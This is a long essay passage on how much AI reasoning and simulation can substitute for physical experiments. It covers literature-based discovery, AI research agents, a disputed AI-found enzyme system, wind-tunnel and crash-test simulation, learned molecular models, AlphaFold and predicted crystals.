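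The frames also fit many theories of why the apple falls. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen mass some 25 orders of magnitude greater than the apple's, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Two apples in the picture would not help, because at half a metre apart they attract each other with a force of under three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal then reveals that the post's example pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains no theory of gravity like Newton's or Einstein's.

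Yudkowsky and titotal are partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky claims only that a superintelligence would consider relativity, while titotal argues that it could not give relativity a high probability. Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so considering a theory means little. Science depends on how much probability a theory can gain, and on that question I think titotal has the stronger argument. Even the story supports this, because a world full of Einsteins studies the message for years and still has two theories of it, until the second frame rules one out and the third forces a major revision of the other.

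titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more than a few frames to work with. It would have most of what people have published, including the results of many purpose-built experiments, and the falling apple tells us little about how much remains to be found there.

Kevin Kelly thinks that reasoning alone can learn little from existing data. In his original essay on "thinkism", on his blog The Technium, he also argues that no AI could think over past fission experiments and come up with working fusion in a day. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later post on the same blog, he suggests that clever people overrate intelligence because they credit it with their own success. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show which questions need new data. Kelly may well be right about ageing and fusion, but to establish it he would have to show that the existing results, taken together, are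 insufficient, and no person can read them all.

### Discoveries that waited for someone to notice

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a way to look for such overlooked answers. He noticed that one set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Another set reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. In 1986 Swanson put the findings together and proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

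Swanson's method, which researchers now call literature-based discovery, is to find one set of papers that links A to B and another that links B to C, when nobody has published a link from A to C. The result is a hypothesis, since a substance can improve a patient's blood without improving the patient's condition. A small trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed the loss of circulation in people with the primary form of Raynaud's but not in people who had it because of another disease, a result Swanson could not have learned from his reading.

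The CRISPR example is also more mixed than Amodei suggests. In 2003 Francisco Mojica worked out without a new experiment that CRISPR was probably a bacterial immune system. He compared the DNA between its repeats with public databases and found matches to viruses. But the databases held far less viral DNA when biologists first saw the repeats in 1987, so some of the delay was due to missing data. Others then needed laboratory work to find out which protein cuts the DNA and what guides it.

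AI systems can now do this kind of reading on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested its agent Co-Scientist in 2024 on a problem that his team had spent most of a decade solving. The problem was to explain how certain stretches of DNA that spread antibiotic resistance move between species of bacteria. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations. Its top explanation was the one his team had reached but not published, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to get into new hosts.

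Part of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper by Penadés's team showed that these stretches of DNA take the tails of viruses, and New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had that paper to work from. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. That step was still useful, and Penadés thinks it would have saved his team years. But it was his laboratory's experiments that showed the first of the five explanations was true.

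Google DeepMind's other example divides the work in the same way. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped and two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging, but if two of the five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

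### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its AI model had found the system in public DNA databases. About 950 copies of Claude had spent 21 hours looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the copies examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidates down to 20.

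One AI agent noticed that an enzyme in certain large viruses sits beside a long row of repeated DNA. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but not of the repeats or the partner gene next to them. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that an ordinary search program would have missed the pattern because it looks only for features specified in advance. They also report that infected bacteria make large amounts of RNA from the repeats. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that the raw data for this RNA finding came from a 2022 experiment.

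Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been studying the same systems for four years. He had shared drafts and unpublished analyses with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed to the newspaper that he and others had known of Mestre's research for years. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre accepts that he cannot show Anthropic used his work. He told CNN that he thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the company implied (CNN report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* likewise found no established evidence that his material had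 reached the model.

The dispute matters a great deal for credit and for how much the case shows about Claude's reasoning, but less for whether the pattern was there to find. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 while searching for new reverse transcriptases, and he later used the same 2022 RNA data to identify the repeats, so existing data evidently contained the pattern. But nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it is useful for editing genes, and Anthropic's scientists now have to find out in the laboratory.

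### Mathematics as science without experiments

Mathematics needs no physical measurements, so progress there gives some idea of what AI can do when thought is the only limit. The table of record networks that DeBardeleben cites covers the degree-diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which each point has at most a certain number of links and can reach any other point within a certain number of steps. With three links and two steps the answer is ten points, since a point has three neighbours and each of those leads to two more. For most larger cases nobody knows the answer. A computer can check a proposed record in moments by counting links and steps. The 192 records set in 2026 improved the entries they affected an average of 2.4 times each. Each record shows that a network larger than the previous record exists, but doesn't prove that it is the largest possible.

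OpenAI's October 2026 release covers much more of mathematics, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, all from an unreleased model. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. That is remarkable for open problems, but it also means that the model did not solve most of them, even though they required no experiments.

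Many of the proofs also have versions in Lean, a proof-checking program. OpenAI warns that those without Lean versions may contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as proved theorems yet. Even when a proof passes Lean, someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion" as results arrive faster than mathematicians can review them.

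### Measuring what thought alone could deliver

Kelly, Amodei, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about how much scientific progress could come from thought alone, and none of them measures it. The successes above can't provide an estimate either, because people usually recount them without saying how many other attempts failed.

A better test would train a model only on what was available before some date, then ask it many questions that later experiments settled. Researchers would have to choose the questions without knowing which ones the model could answer, and count its confident wrong answers as well as its right ones. Penadés ran something like this test with a single question. A large version would give only a minimum for the share of questions that existing data could answer, because a better reasoner might find answers in the same data that the model missed.

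## Simulation in place of physical tests in engineering

Engineers usually know the physical laws that govern what they build, so they can often calculate the result of a test instead of running it. They already do this for wings, cars and weapons, and similar methods help them check chip designs and train robots. How much time AI could save this way depends on how many physical tests simulations can replace.

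### How a simulation works

To simulate the air around a wing, an engineer starts with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody can solve them exactly for a whole aircraft, so a program divides the air into a grid of small cells and calculates, one short time step after another, how the air in each cell affects its neighbours. The grid misses eddies smaller than a cell. The engineer therefore adds a formula that estimates their average effect, usually with constants fitted to experiments.

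The engineer then has to check that the program solves its equations accurately (verification), for example by shrinking the cells and seeing whether the answer changes. After that, the engineer has to compare the results with measurements of the real system to see whether the equations and formulas were the right ones (validation).

The Norwegian oil platform Sleipner A sank in August 1991 because of poor verification. Its designers used too coarse a grid for part of the concrete base and underestimated the shear stress there by about 47%. The base cracked while engineers were lowering it into a fjord. A more careful calculation afterwards, which needed no new experiment, predicted that the base would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it had failed.

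### Why knowing the laws is not enough

Turbulence shows why engineers rely on approximations even when they know the equations. How turbulent a flow is depends mainly on its Reynolds number, which is speed times size divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity. As this number rises, the smallest eddies become smaller relative to the largest.

If the Reynolds number rises tenfold, the smallest eddies become about 5.6 times smaller, so the grid needs 5.6 times as many cells in each of three directions, or about 178 times as many in total. The simulation also needs about 5.6 times as many time steps. The calculation therefore takes 1,000 times as much computation, which is the cube of the increase in Reynolds number. *Direct numerical simulation of water-ethanol flows in a T-mixer* (2016) gives the same cubic rule and describes Reynolds numbers of 1,000 to 10,000 as moderate. An airliner's wing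 operates at Reynolds numbers in the tens of millions.

In *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, Yang and Griffin (2020) estimated how much computation it takes to simulate air flowing along a flat plate. They compared simulating eddies of every size with large-eddy simulation, which calculates the big eddies and estimates the small ones. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents.

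| Method | What formulas estimate | Cost grows as | Cost of a tenfold higher Reynolds number | Gain in Reynolds number from 3,000 times more computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full resolution | Nothing | Re^2.91 | 810 times | 16-fold |
| Large-eddy, wall resolved | Small eddies away from the surface | Re^2.72 | 520 times | 19-fold |
| Large-eddy, wall modelled | Small eddies and the flow close to the surface | Re^1.14 | 14 times | 1,100-fold |

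Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor at Stanford, told Keith Button of the magazine *Aerospace America* in about 2022 that custom chips might eventually run aircraft simulations 3,000 times faster than the processors of the time. Even then, fully resolved simulations could reach a Reynolds number only 16 times higher, so a good approximation can help far more than faster chips.

Approximations tend to fail in particular conditions, though. Aircraft designers mostly use a method called RANS, which needs less computation and estimates the average effect of all the turbulence. According to Alonso, RANS and large-eddy simulation give similar results for an airliner in level cruise, and RANS takes two to four hours on 500 processor cores. But when a wing is close to stalling, the air separates from its surface, and the two methods can differ by 10 to 15% on the maximum lift, which engineers need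 to work out the minimum take-off speed.

### Chaos and forecast horizons

Even a perfect simulation of a chaotic system goes wrong eventually if the starting measurements are slightly off. The Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Then:

forecast horizon = Lyapunov time × ln(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000,000), or about 14, Lyapunov times. If errors double every day, as in the earlier example from Amodei's list, the Lyapunov time is 1.44 days and the extra precision adds about 20 days. Weather forecasts would probably gain less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and forecasts may have a limit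 of a few weeks.

Better reasoning can't remove the limit that chaos puts on prediction. But engineers usually need averages, such as the lift on a wing over a minute, rather than the path of each eddy, and those averages can be predictable even when the details are not. Chaos therefore restricts weather forecasting much more than wing design. It can matter when simulating a car crash, where a tiny difference may decide which way a beam buckles, but two real crashes can differ for the same reason.

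### Wings and wind tunnels

Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which entered service in 1982, and 11 for the 787, which followed in 2011. These figures come from *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a talk by one of the company's chief engineers. Boeing (2003) reported a smaller drop, from more than 50 wing configurations to no more than a dozen, and credited better simulation. The company may have counted differently in the two sources, but the number clearly fell a lot.

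Boeing still planned more than 15,000 hours of wind tunnel time for the 787, equivalent to running one tunnel day and night for more than 20 months (Boeing, 2004). Engineers could discard weak designs on the computer, but they still measured the promising ones in detail in the tunnel. According to Ball, the 787's aerodynamic design also drew on lessons from existing aircraft, so the simulations were helping to refine a familiar kind of wing.

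Total development time did not fall. The 767 took just over four years from launch to airline service, and the 787 took seven and a half. Much of the delay came from suppliers and from building a large airliner out of composites, so it is weak evidence about the value of simulating airflow. But errors in structural simulation did cause one delay. Air & Space Magazine's *Then & Now* reports that Boeing had already tested a full-size section of the composite wing to destruction. Then a ground test in 2009 found higher strains where the wing joins the fuselage than the company's models had predicted. Boeing had to reinforce the join, which delayed the first flight by nearly six months.

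### Crash tests

Car companies have gone further in removing prototypes. According to Dassault Systèmes (2020), BMW developed the 6 Series Gran Coupé, launched in 2012, without building crash prototypes before ordering the production tools. Dassault sells the software BMW used, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. It also says its engineers improved the software by repeatedly comparing its results with real crash tests.

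Volkswagen used part of the saving from simulation to do extra testing on the computer. Markus Biewendt, the company's head of vehicle safety, told Grant (2021), in *VW to eliminate prototypes from crash testing*, that simulation had saved some prototypes over the years. In a longer version of the interview that Keysight published, he said that as a result the company could handle more complex scenarios "with the same amount of testing". Volkswagen aimed to drop physical tests during development and keep only those required before a car goes on sale.

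Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, began to count simulated frontal crashes toward its ratings in 2026. It still crashes whole cars in four kinds of front and side test, the same number as before. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that real crashes cost too much to cover every combination of body size, seat and speed, so simulations cover some of the rest.

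Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) requires a carmaker to submit its simulations at least two weeks before it runs two physical tests on a sled, a rig that reproduces the deceleration of a crash. The carmaker therefore can't quietly adjust its model after seeing the results. The simulated and measured injury values must differ by less than 30% of the permitted limit, which is a wide margin.

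Cars reach the market faster than they used to. A Western company typically took about five years to develop a model in the 1980s, and the fastest companies now take about two. Simulation probably contributed, but so did shared parts and overlapping stages of design. Japanese companies were already more than a year faster than Western ones in the 1980s, when crash simulation was just coming into use.

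### Nuclear weapons after 1992

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, or about 22 a year, and then stopped. Its laboratories now assess the weapons through a programme called stockpile stewardship, which combines simulation with laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing parts. Some of the experiments use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

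Simulation has entirely replaced full tests of US nuclear weapons, although secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well. The simulations rely heavily on the old tests, because designers check and adjust their programs against measurements from them. Designers also mostly use the simulations to predict whether a tested design will still work as it ages or after engineers replace some parts, which is easier than predicting how a new design will behave. The work is still slow. Engineers began full development of the B61-12, a refurbished bomb, in 2012 and finished the first one in 2021.

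Nuclear weapons design also provides a clear example of a calculation that left out relevant physics. In March 1954, the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific released 15 megatons, though its designers had calculated about 6. They had treated one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, as practically inert, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which increased the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

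A milder failure occurred at the National Ignition Facility in California, despite far better computers. The facility uses lasers to compress a small capsule of fusion fuel. Simulations had suggested the fuel would ignite by 2012, but the experiments fell far short. Researchers later found that the very thin plastic membrane holding the capsule disturbed the implosion much more than they expected. They achieved ignition in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and improved simulations.

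### Where regulators accept simulation

Aviation regulators accept analysis alone mainly for designs close to ones that engineers have already tested. The American regulator, the FAA, allows structural analysis alone only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Under *CS 25.301 Loads*, from the European regulator EASA, simulation may be enough to determine the forces on an aircraft in flight if the aircraft resembles an approved one and wind-tunnel and flight data support the method, but a new type generally needs flight tests. Composite airframes also still depend heavily on physical testing, according to Herman and Doeland's *Reliability of Composite Analysis*.

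Button reports that the FAA accepts "certification by analysis" for minor changes, such as adding an antenna already certified on a related model. Manufacturers otherwise need 12 to 18 months of certification flights. Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for airliners told him that simulation could eventually replace half of those flights. One obstacle is that regulators care a great deal about failures, such as a jammed flap, but engineers have mostly modelled normal operation, as Cook (2025) points out in *Enabling Model-Based Aircraft Certification*.

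Physical tests carry their own risks. In 2011 a Gulfstream G650 stalled during a take-off test with one engine at idle and crashed, killing all four people aboard. American investigators concluded that the company could have recognised its target speed was too low by checking it with a simulation. Simulation can be valuable even when nobody would accept it as final proof.

Car regulators have also begun to accept simulations in place of some physical tests. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) says the company is the first to replace some physical crash tests in Germany with simulations that officially count as equivalent.

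### What AI surrogate models have changed

A surrogate model is a neural network trained on many past simulations or measurements. It predicts the result for a new case without solving the equations step by step.

Weather forecasting has the best record so far. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular use. The centre reported that the model beat its physics-based forecast on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. But the turbulence researcher Duraisamy notes in the 2025 essay *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that such models depend on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on ways of combining them with measurements.

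The evidence in engineering is thinner. BMW has trained models on old crash data to predict forces on the lower leg, according to CoreWeave's *Why Crash Test Is an Ideal Use Case for AI*, which is marketing material and gives no error rates in its summary. Claims of enormous speed-ups call for caution, because when Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers in 2024 that claimed machine learning had beaten standard methods on fluid problems, they found that 60 had compared it with a weak version of those methods. A model trained only on Reynolds-averaged (RANS) simulations of airflow will also tend to repeat their errors near stall.

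Even an accurate surrogate model saves little time if simulation was not the slow step. Cutting a four-hour calculation to one second lets a designer try thousands more shapes, but certification flights still take a year or more. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address about 30% of what holds commercial aviation back, which by Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.4 times. He admits that the analysis is simplistic.

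### Better approximations and missing physics

Optimists can reply that this record reflects the limits of human engineers. A better reasoner could find approximations as useful as the wall model, which reduces computing time far more than any likely improvement in chips would. It could also check every assumption in a design, which no human team has time to do. Sleipner's designers needed only a finer grid, and Castle Bravo's needed to ask what fast neutrons do to lithium-7, which they could have investigated in a laboratory.

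I think this reply is strong for errors that follow from known physics, but weaker when the answer depends on facts that somebody has to measure about a particular object, such as tiny flaws in a fuel capsule or a composite joint. A better reasoner might still work out which flaws matter and ask for a few quick measurements instead of a full prototype.

Regulators would need a reason to trust an AI system's predictions in conditions that nobody has tested. Its developers could build that trust as carmakers do with Euro NCAP, by submitting the predictions before each physical test. This would take many tests at first, and perhaps far fewer once the system had a long record of accurate predictions for unfamiliar designs.

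## Machine-learned models of molecules, proteins and materials

Chemists have had the equation that governs molecules since 1926. Like aircraft designers with the equations for airflow, they can't solve it exactly for most cases they care about. Some machine-learning models learn instead from approximate solutions, which computers can produce in large quantities. Others, such as AlphaFold, learn from structures that people measured in laboratories over decades. The kind of data a model learned from strongly affects what it can replace.

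### From the Schrödinger equation to learned potentials

The Schrödinger equation gives the energy of a group of atoms. Differences in energy determine whether a reaction happens, a drug binds or a crystal holds together. The computation needed to solve the equation exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use an approximation called coupled cluster for their most trusted calculations. Its computation grows as the seventh power of the system's size, according to *Latent space design of interatomic potentials* (2026), so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the computation by 128.

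Density functional theory (DFT) takes much less computation. It works with the density of the electrons, meaning how concentrated they are at each point in space, instead of tracking how they all move together. The computation grows roughly as the cube of the molecule's size, so doubling the size takes only about eight times as much. DFT would be exact if chemists knew the exact form of one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the subtler quantum effects between electrons. Nobody knows it, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximations.

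Small errors in energy matter because reaction rates and binding strengths depend on it exponentially. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) changes a predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it about 160-fold. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, say that predicting experiments reliably requires accuracy of about 1 kcal/mol. They trained a neural network called Skala to supply the missing term in density functional theory (DFT), using about 400,000 energy differences from more accurate methods. Skala's weighted error on a standard set of chemical problems is 2.8 kcal/mol, lower than that of kinds of DFT that need more computation.

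A learned interatomic potential is a surrogate model trained on DFT results, which puts it one step further from the original equation. It predicts energies and forces from the positions of the atoms, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, trained at Meta on about half a billion structures, and reports that these models cut calculations from hours to less than a second. Simulating how atoms move can take millions of steps, so this speedup allows many simulations that nobody could have run with DFT.

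### Errors that pass down the chain

Like the surrogate models of airflow, a potential trained only on DFT repeats DFT's errors and adds some of its own. The added errors are now very small, at least for simple alloys. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, compared 14 potentials with a DFT database that none had trained on. They also found that DFT databases typically differed from one another by 6 to 8 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. After they adjusted for differences in reference energies, the best potential matched the test database as closely as a second DFT database did. Further improvement on this test would mean little, because nobody knows which database is right.

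Agreement with experiment is much worse. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested potentials against measurements of about 1,500 minerals. UMA's predicted densities were off by 5.3% on average, more than the 2 to 3% that practical uses allow, and its predictions of Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, were off by 79%. Models trained on more data completed more simulations without breaking down, but they were not proportionally more accurate. Hart and Pursley found that a similar failure on stiffness shrank once they corrected mismatches in the comparison, so similar mismatches may account for some of the 79%, though the density errors are harder to explain this way.

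Learned potentials can therefore replace many DFT calculations, especially when researchers screen large numbers of candidates. To replace measurements, they would need better training data, either from experiments or from methods such as coupled cluster.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms, because amino acids that tend to mutate together are often in contact in the folded protein. It then outputs coordinates for each atom, with a confidence score.

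AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been adding to since 1971. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) say in *A new golden age of discovery* that measuring one structure with X-rays costs about $100,000 and can take years. At that price, AlphaFold's training data would have cost about $17 billion.

Measurements include every physical effect, even those nobody can calculate, so AlphaFold does not inherit the errors of DFT. But laboratories can't quickly produce another 50 years of measurements, whereas anyone with enough computers can generate more DFT data. AlphaFold is also less reliable for kinds of structure that are rare in the archive.

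Researchers test such models every two years in CASP, a competition to predict structures before the measurements are public. According to CASP, many predictions rivalled experimental accuracy in 2020, but progress seemed to level off in some areas in 2024. Assessors are still judging the 2026 round, and CASP (2026) plans to release the results at the end of November.

Newer models, including AlphaFold 3 and the open-source Boltz-2, predict how a protein and a drug molecule fit together, a task called co-folding. Their training data contain much less information about unusual drugs. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* reports that in a 2025 test on 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended, accuracy fell steadily as the structures became less like the training examples, to about 20% for the least familiar. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has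 a Ways to Go*, points out that an older benchmark had made the models look better partly because it contained near-copies of structures in the training data. He also gives the optimistic view that most drug research concerns familiar proteins, for which the models work well.

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, says its new system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in the 2025 test. That would be a large advance, but outsiders can't easily check the claim because, as Scientific American reports, the company has kept the system private.

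### Eighty years of experiments in one year

By 2022 Google DeepMind had published AlphaFold's structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year.

The estimate of hours is plausible, at 1,500 per protein, or about nine months of full-time work. The estimate of 80 years is harder to justify. Scientists add roughly 15,000 structures to the archive each year, and at that rate 200 million structures would take about 13,000 years. To finish in 80 years, they would have to increase their output by about 9% every year. Output grew at about that rate between 2000 and 2020 but has grown more slowly since.

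Nobody would have tried to measure all 200 million, though, because many are close relatives. In 2023 Inigo Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues sorted the predictions into about 2.3 million groups with similar shapes, leaving out proteins that resembled no others. Measuring one from each group would take about 150 years at the present rate. The 80 years are therefore far too short for the full list, but may be close to the time needed for the proteins scientists would have wanted most.

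The comparison also leaves out the decades of experiments that AlphaFold learned from, and it treats a prediction as equal to a measurement. The database's managers rated about 35% of the predictions as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that experiments reveal details AlphaFold does not, including some that matter for how drugs work.

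### What a predicted structure is worth

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data in 2023. Many matched closely, but even some very high-confidence predictions had parts in the wrong place. They concluded that predicted structures are exceptionally useful hypotheses that speed up measurement but do not replace it. For example, crystallographers often need a rough model of a protein before they can interpret their X-ray data, and AlphaFold can provide one in minutes.

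For some purposes, a predicted protein structure is as good as a measured one. In 2024, Jiankun Lyu and colleagues used both kinds to search for molecules that bind to two human proteins, then had hundreds of the most promising molecules made and tested them. About half of the molecules chosen for one protein worked, and about a quarter of those chosen for the other, whichever kind of structure was used. A laboratory with a good predicted structure could have started the search without waiting for a measured one.

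Protein design has improved even more. Around 2022, researchers often had to test thousands of computer-designed proteins to find a few that bound to a chosen target. BindCraft, which runs AlphaFold in reverse to design such proteins, had an average success rate of 46% in laboratory tests that Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025. Antibodies are harder to design. Chai Discovery reported the same year that 16% of its antibody designs worked, and that it found at least one working design for half of its 52 targets after testing no more than 20 designs for each. These are the developers' own results, but they come from real experiments. Each test takes as long as before, but researchers need far fewer tests and perhaps fewer successive rounds of testing.

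### Predicting how strongly a drug binds

Drug chemists need to know where a molecule binds to a protein and how strongly it binds (its affinity). The most trusted way to calculate affinity is to simulate the molecule and the protein atom by atom, which is slow. Boltz-2 predicts affinity in seconds. Its predictions have correlations of 0.62 to 0.66 with measured values on three common benchmarks, so they explain about 40% of the variation.

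Boltz-2 can be useful for choosing which molecules to test. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) found that it ranked a molecule that binds above one that doesn't about 75% of the time, compared with 58 to 65% for docking programs, which score how well a molecule fits into a protein. But Boltz-2's predictions barely changed when researchers moved the molecule or altered the part of the protein it binds to, which suggests that the model mostly relies on resemblance to its training examples. For a class of drugs called molecular glues, its predictions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the measurements for four of six proteins. However, one researcher found an error in the training data that Boltz-2 did not reproduce, and argued that the model must have learned some physics.

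Other results suggest that structures contribute surprisingly little to these predictions. *STORM* (2026) describes a model that uses no three-dimensional structures but roughly matches Boltz-2 on the same three benchmarks, although its training data included both proteins tested in one of them. Gilson, Eberhardt and Škrinjar reported that when CASP's organisers gave competitors the measured structures in 2024, the competitors' affinity predictions did not improve. In *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), Boltz-2 and a model based only on the drug molecules agreed well for just one of four proteins, so a chemist would have to run experiments to find out which model was right about the other three.

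Isomorphic Labs claims its system predicts binding affinity more accurately than slow physical simulations on some benchmarks. If that holds for unfamiliar proteins, chemists could make and test far fewer molecules. But the announcement gives no laboratory hit rates. A molecule that binds well can still be poisonous or break down before it reaches the right organ.

### Millions of predicted crystals

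In 2023 Google DeepMind used a model called GNoME to propose 2.2 million new crystals, of which it classed about 380,000 as stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no combination of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads the company's science programme, repeats its estimate that this was worth 800 years of scientific progress. That is 475 stable crystals a year, so the estimate measures progress by the number of crystals predicted to be stable, whether or not anyone can make or use them.

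The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the GNoME list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements, which rules out most practical uses. Many others looked like small variations on known compounds. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) found a more mixed picture in a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals. Only 3.6% used a combination of elements found in any compound in a large database of crystals known since 1980, but 77% had a familiar ratio of elements. The sample may not be typical, because Google DeepMind did not fully explain how it chose it.

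It is also uncertain whether many of the predicted crystals are stable. According to *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025), about 554,000 GNoME structures lie within 1 meV per atom of the limit for stability. Hart and Pursley's DFT databases typically disagreed by several times that much for alloys. Some of the errors cancel when chemists compare similar compounds, but another database could well classify many borderline crystals differently.

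Even a correct calculation of stability leaves out a lot, because it usually assumes absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal. Real materials are often disordered, with different elements sharing the same positions at random, and *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) notes that this disorder can decide whether a material forms. According to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), predicting which crystals chemists can make is an unsolved problem.

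Laboratory tests are the best evidence, though there are few of them. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, trained a model to judge which predicted crystals chemists could make. They applied it to GNoME and two other databases, tried to make 16 of the crystals, and succeeded with seven. The experiments took only three days. That is a good result, but these were hand-picked candidates, so it does not mean that 44% of GNoME's crystals are makeable. Making a crystal also does not show that it is useful. (Robots at the A-Lab in California have tried to make predicted materials too.)

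Microsoft's MatterGen gradually turns a random arrangement of atoms into a crystal that should have a property the researcher specifies. Claudio Zeni and colleagues used it to generate materials with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. In 2025 they reported that they had made one of these materials, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that they had made a disordered compound known since 1972, which was in MatterGen's training data. The predicted stiffness was still fairly close to the measured value, but if he is right, the experiment is not evidence that MatterGen can discover new materials.

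A high novelty score alone is weak evidence, because anyone can get a "new" structure by moving the atoms of a known crystal far enough, as *SymADiT* (2026) points out. The number of generated structures that chemists have made and found useful would be a better measure, but for now it is very small.

### How much time these models have saved

The clearest time savings in drug development come before human trials. Insilico Medicine reported in 2025 that, across 22 molecules, it had taken an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for final safety tests. It puts the usual time at two and a half to four years. Both the figures and the choice of comparison are the company's own. If a drug takes 12 years to develop, saving two of them speeds up development by a factor of 1.2. Most of the other ten years go on safety tests, clinical trials and approval. Better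 predictions of binding do not shorten these steps directly, but they could help if they led to drugs that failed less often.

New materials commonly take 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to the market, and these models are too recent for anyone to know how much they will shorten that. In an early example, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI and physical calculations in 2023 to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours. The whole project, including making one of the materials and building a working test battery, took about nine months, so even instant screening would have shortened it by only a few days.

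## Simulating whole cells and organisms

A chemist can know that a drug binds to a protein without knowing how the cell will respond. The cell may compensate by switching on other genes, or it may die. A virtual cell is a computer model meant to predict such responses. With a good one for *E. coli*, McCarty's researcher could find out without a week of cloning whether the bacterium will make her plant protein.

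To replace experiments in general, a virtual cell would have to predict how an untested cell type responds to an untested intervention. The prediction is much easier if only one of the two is new. If biologists have already silenced a gene in ten cell types, the average of the ten results is a decent guess for an eleventh.

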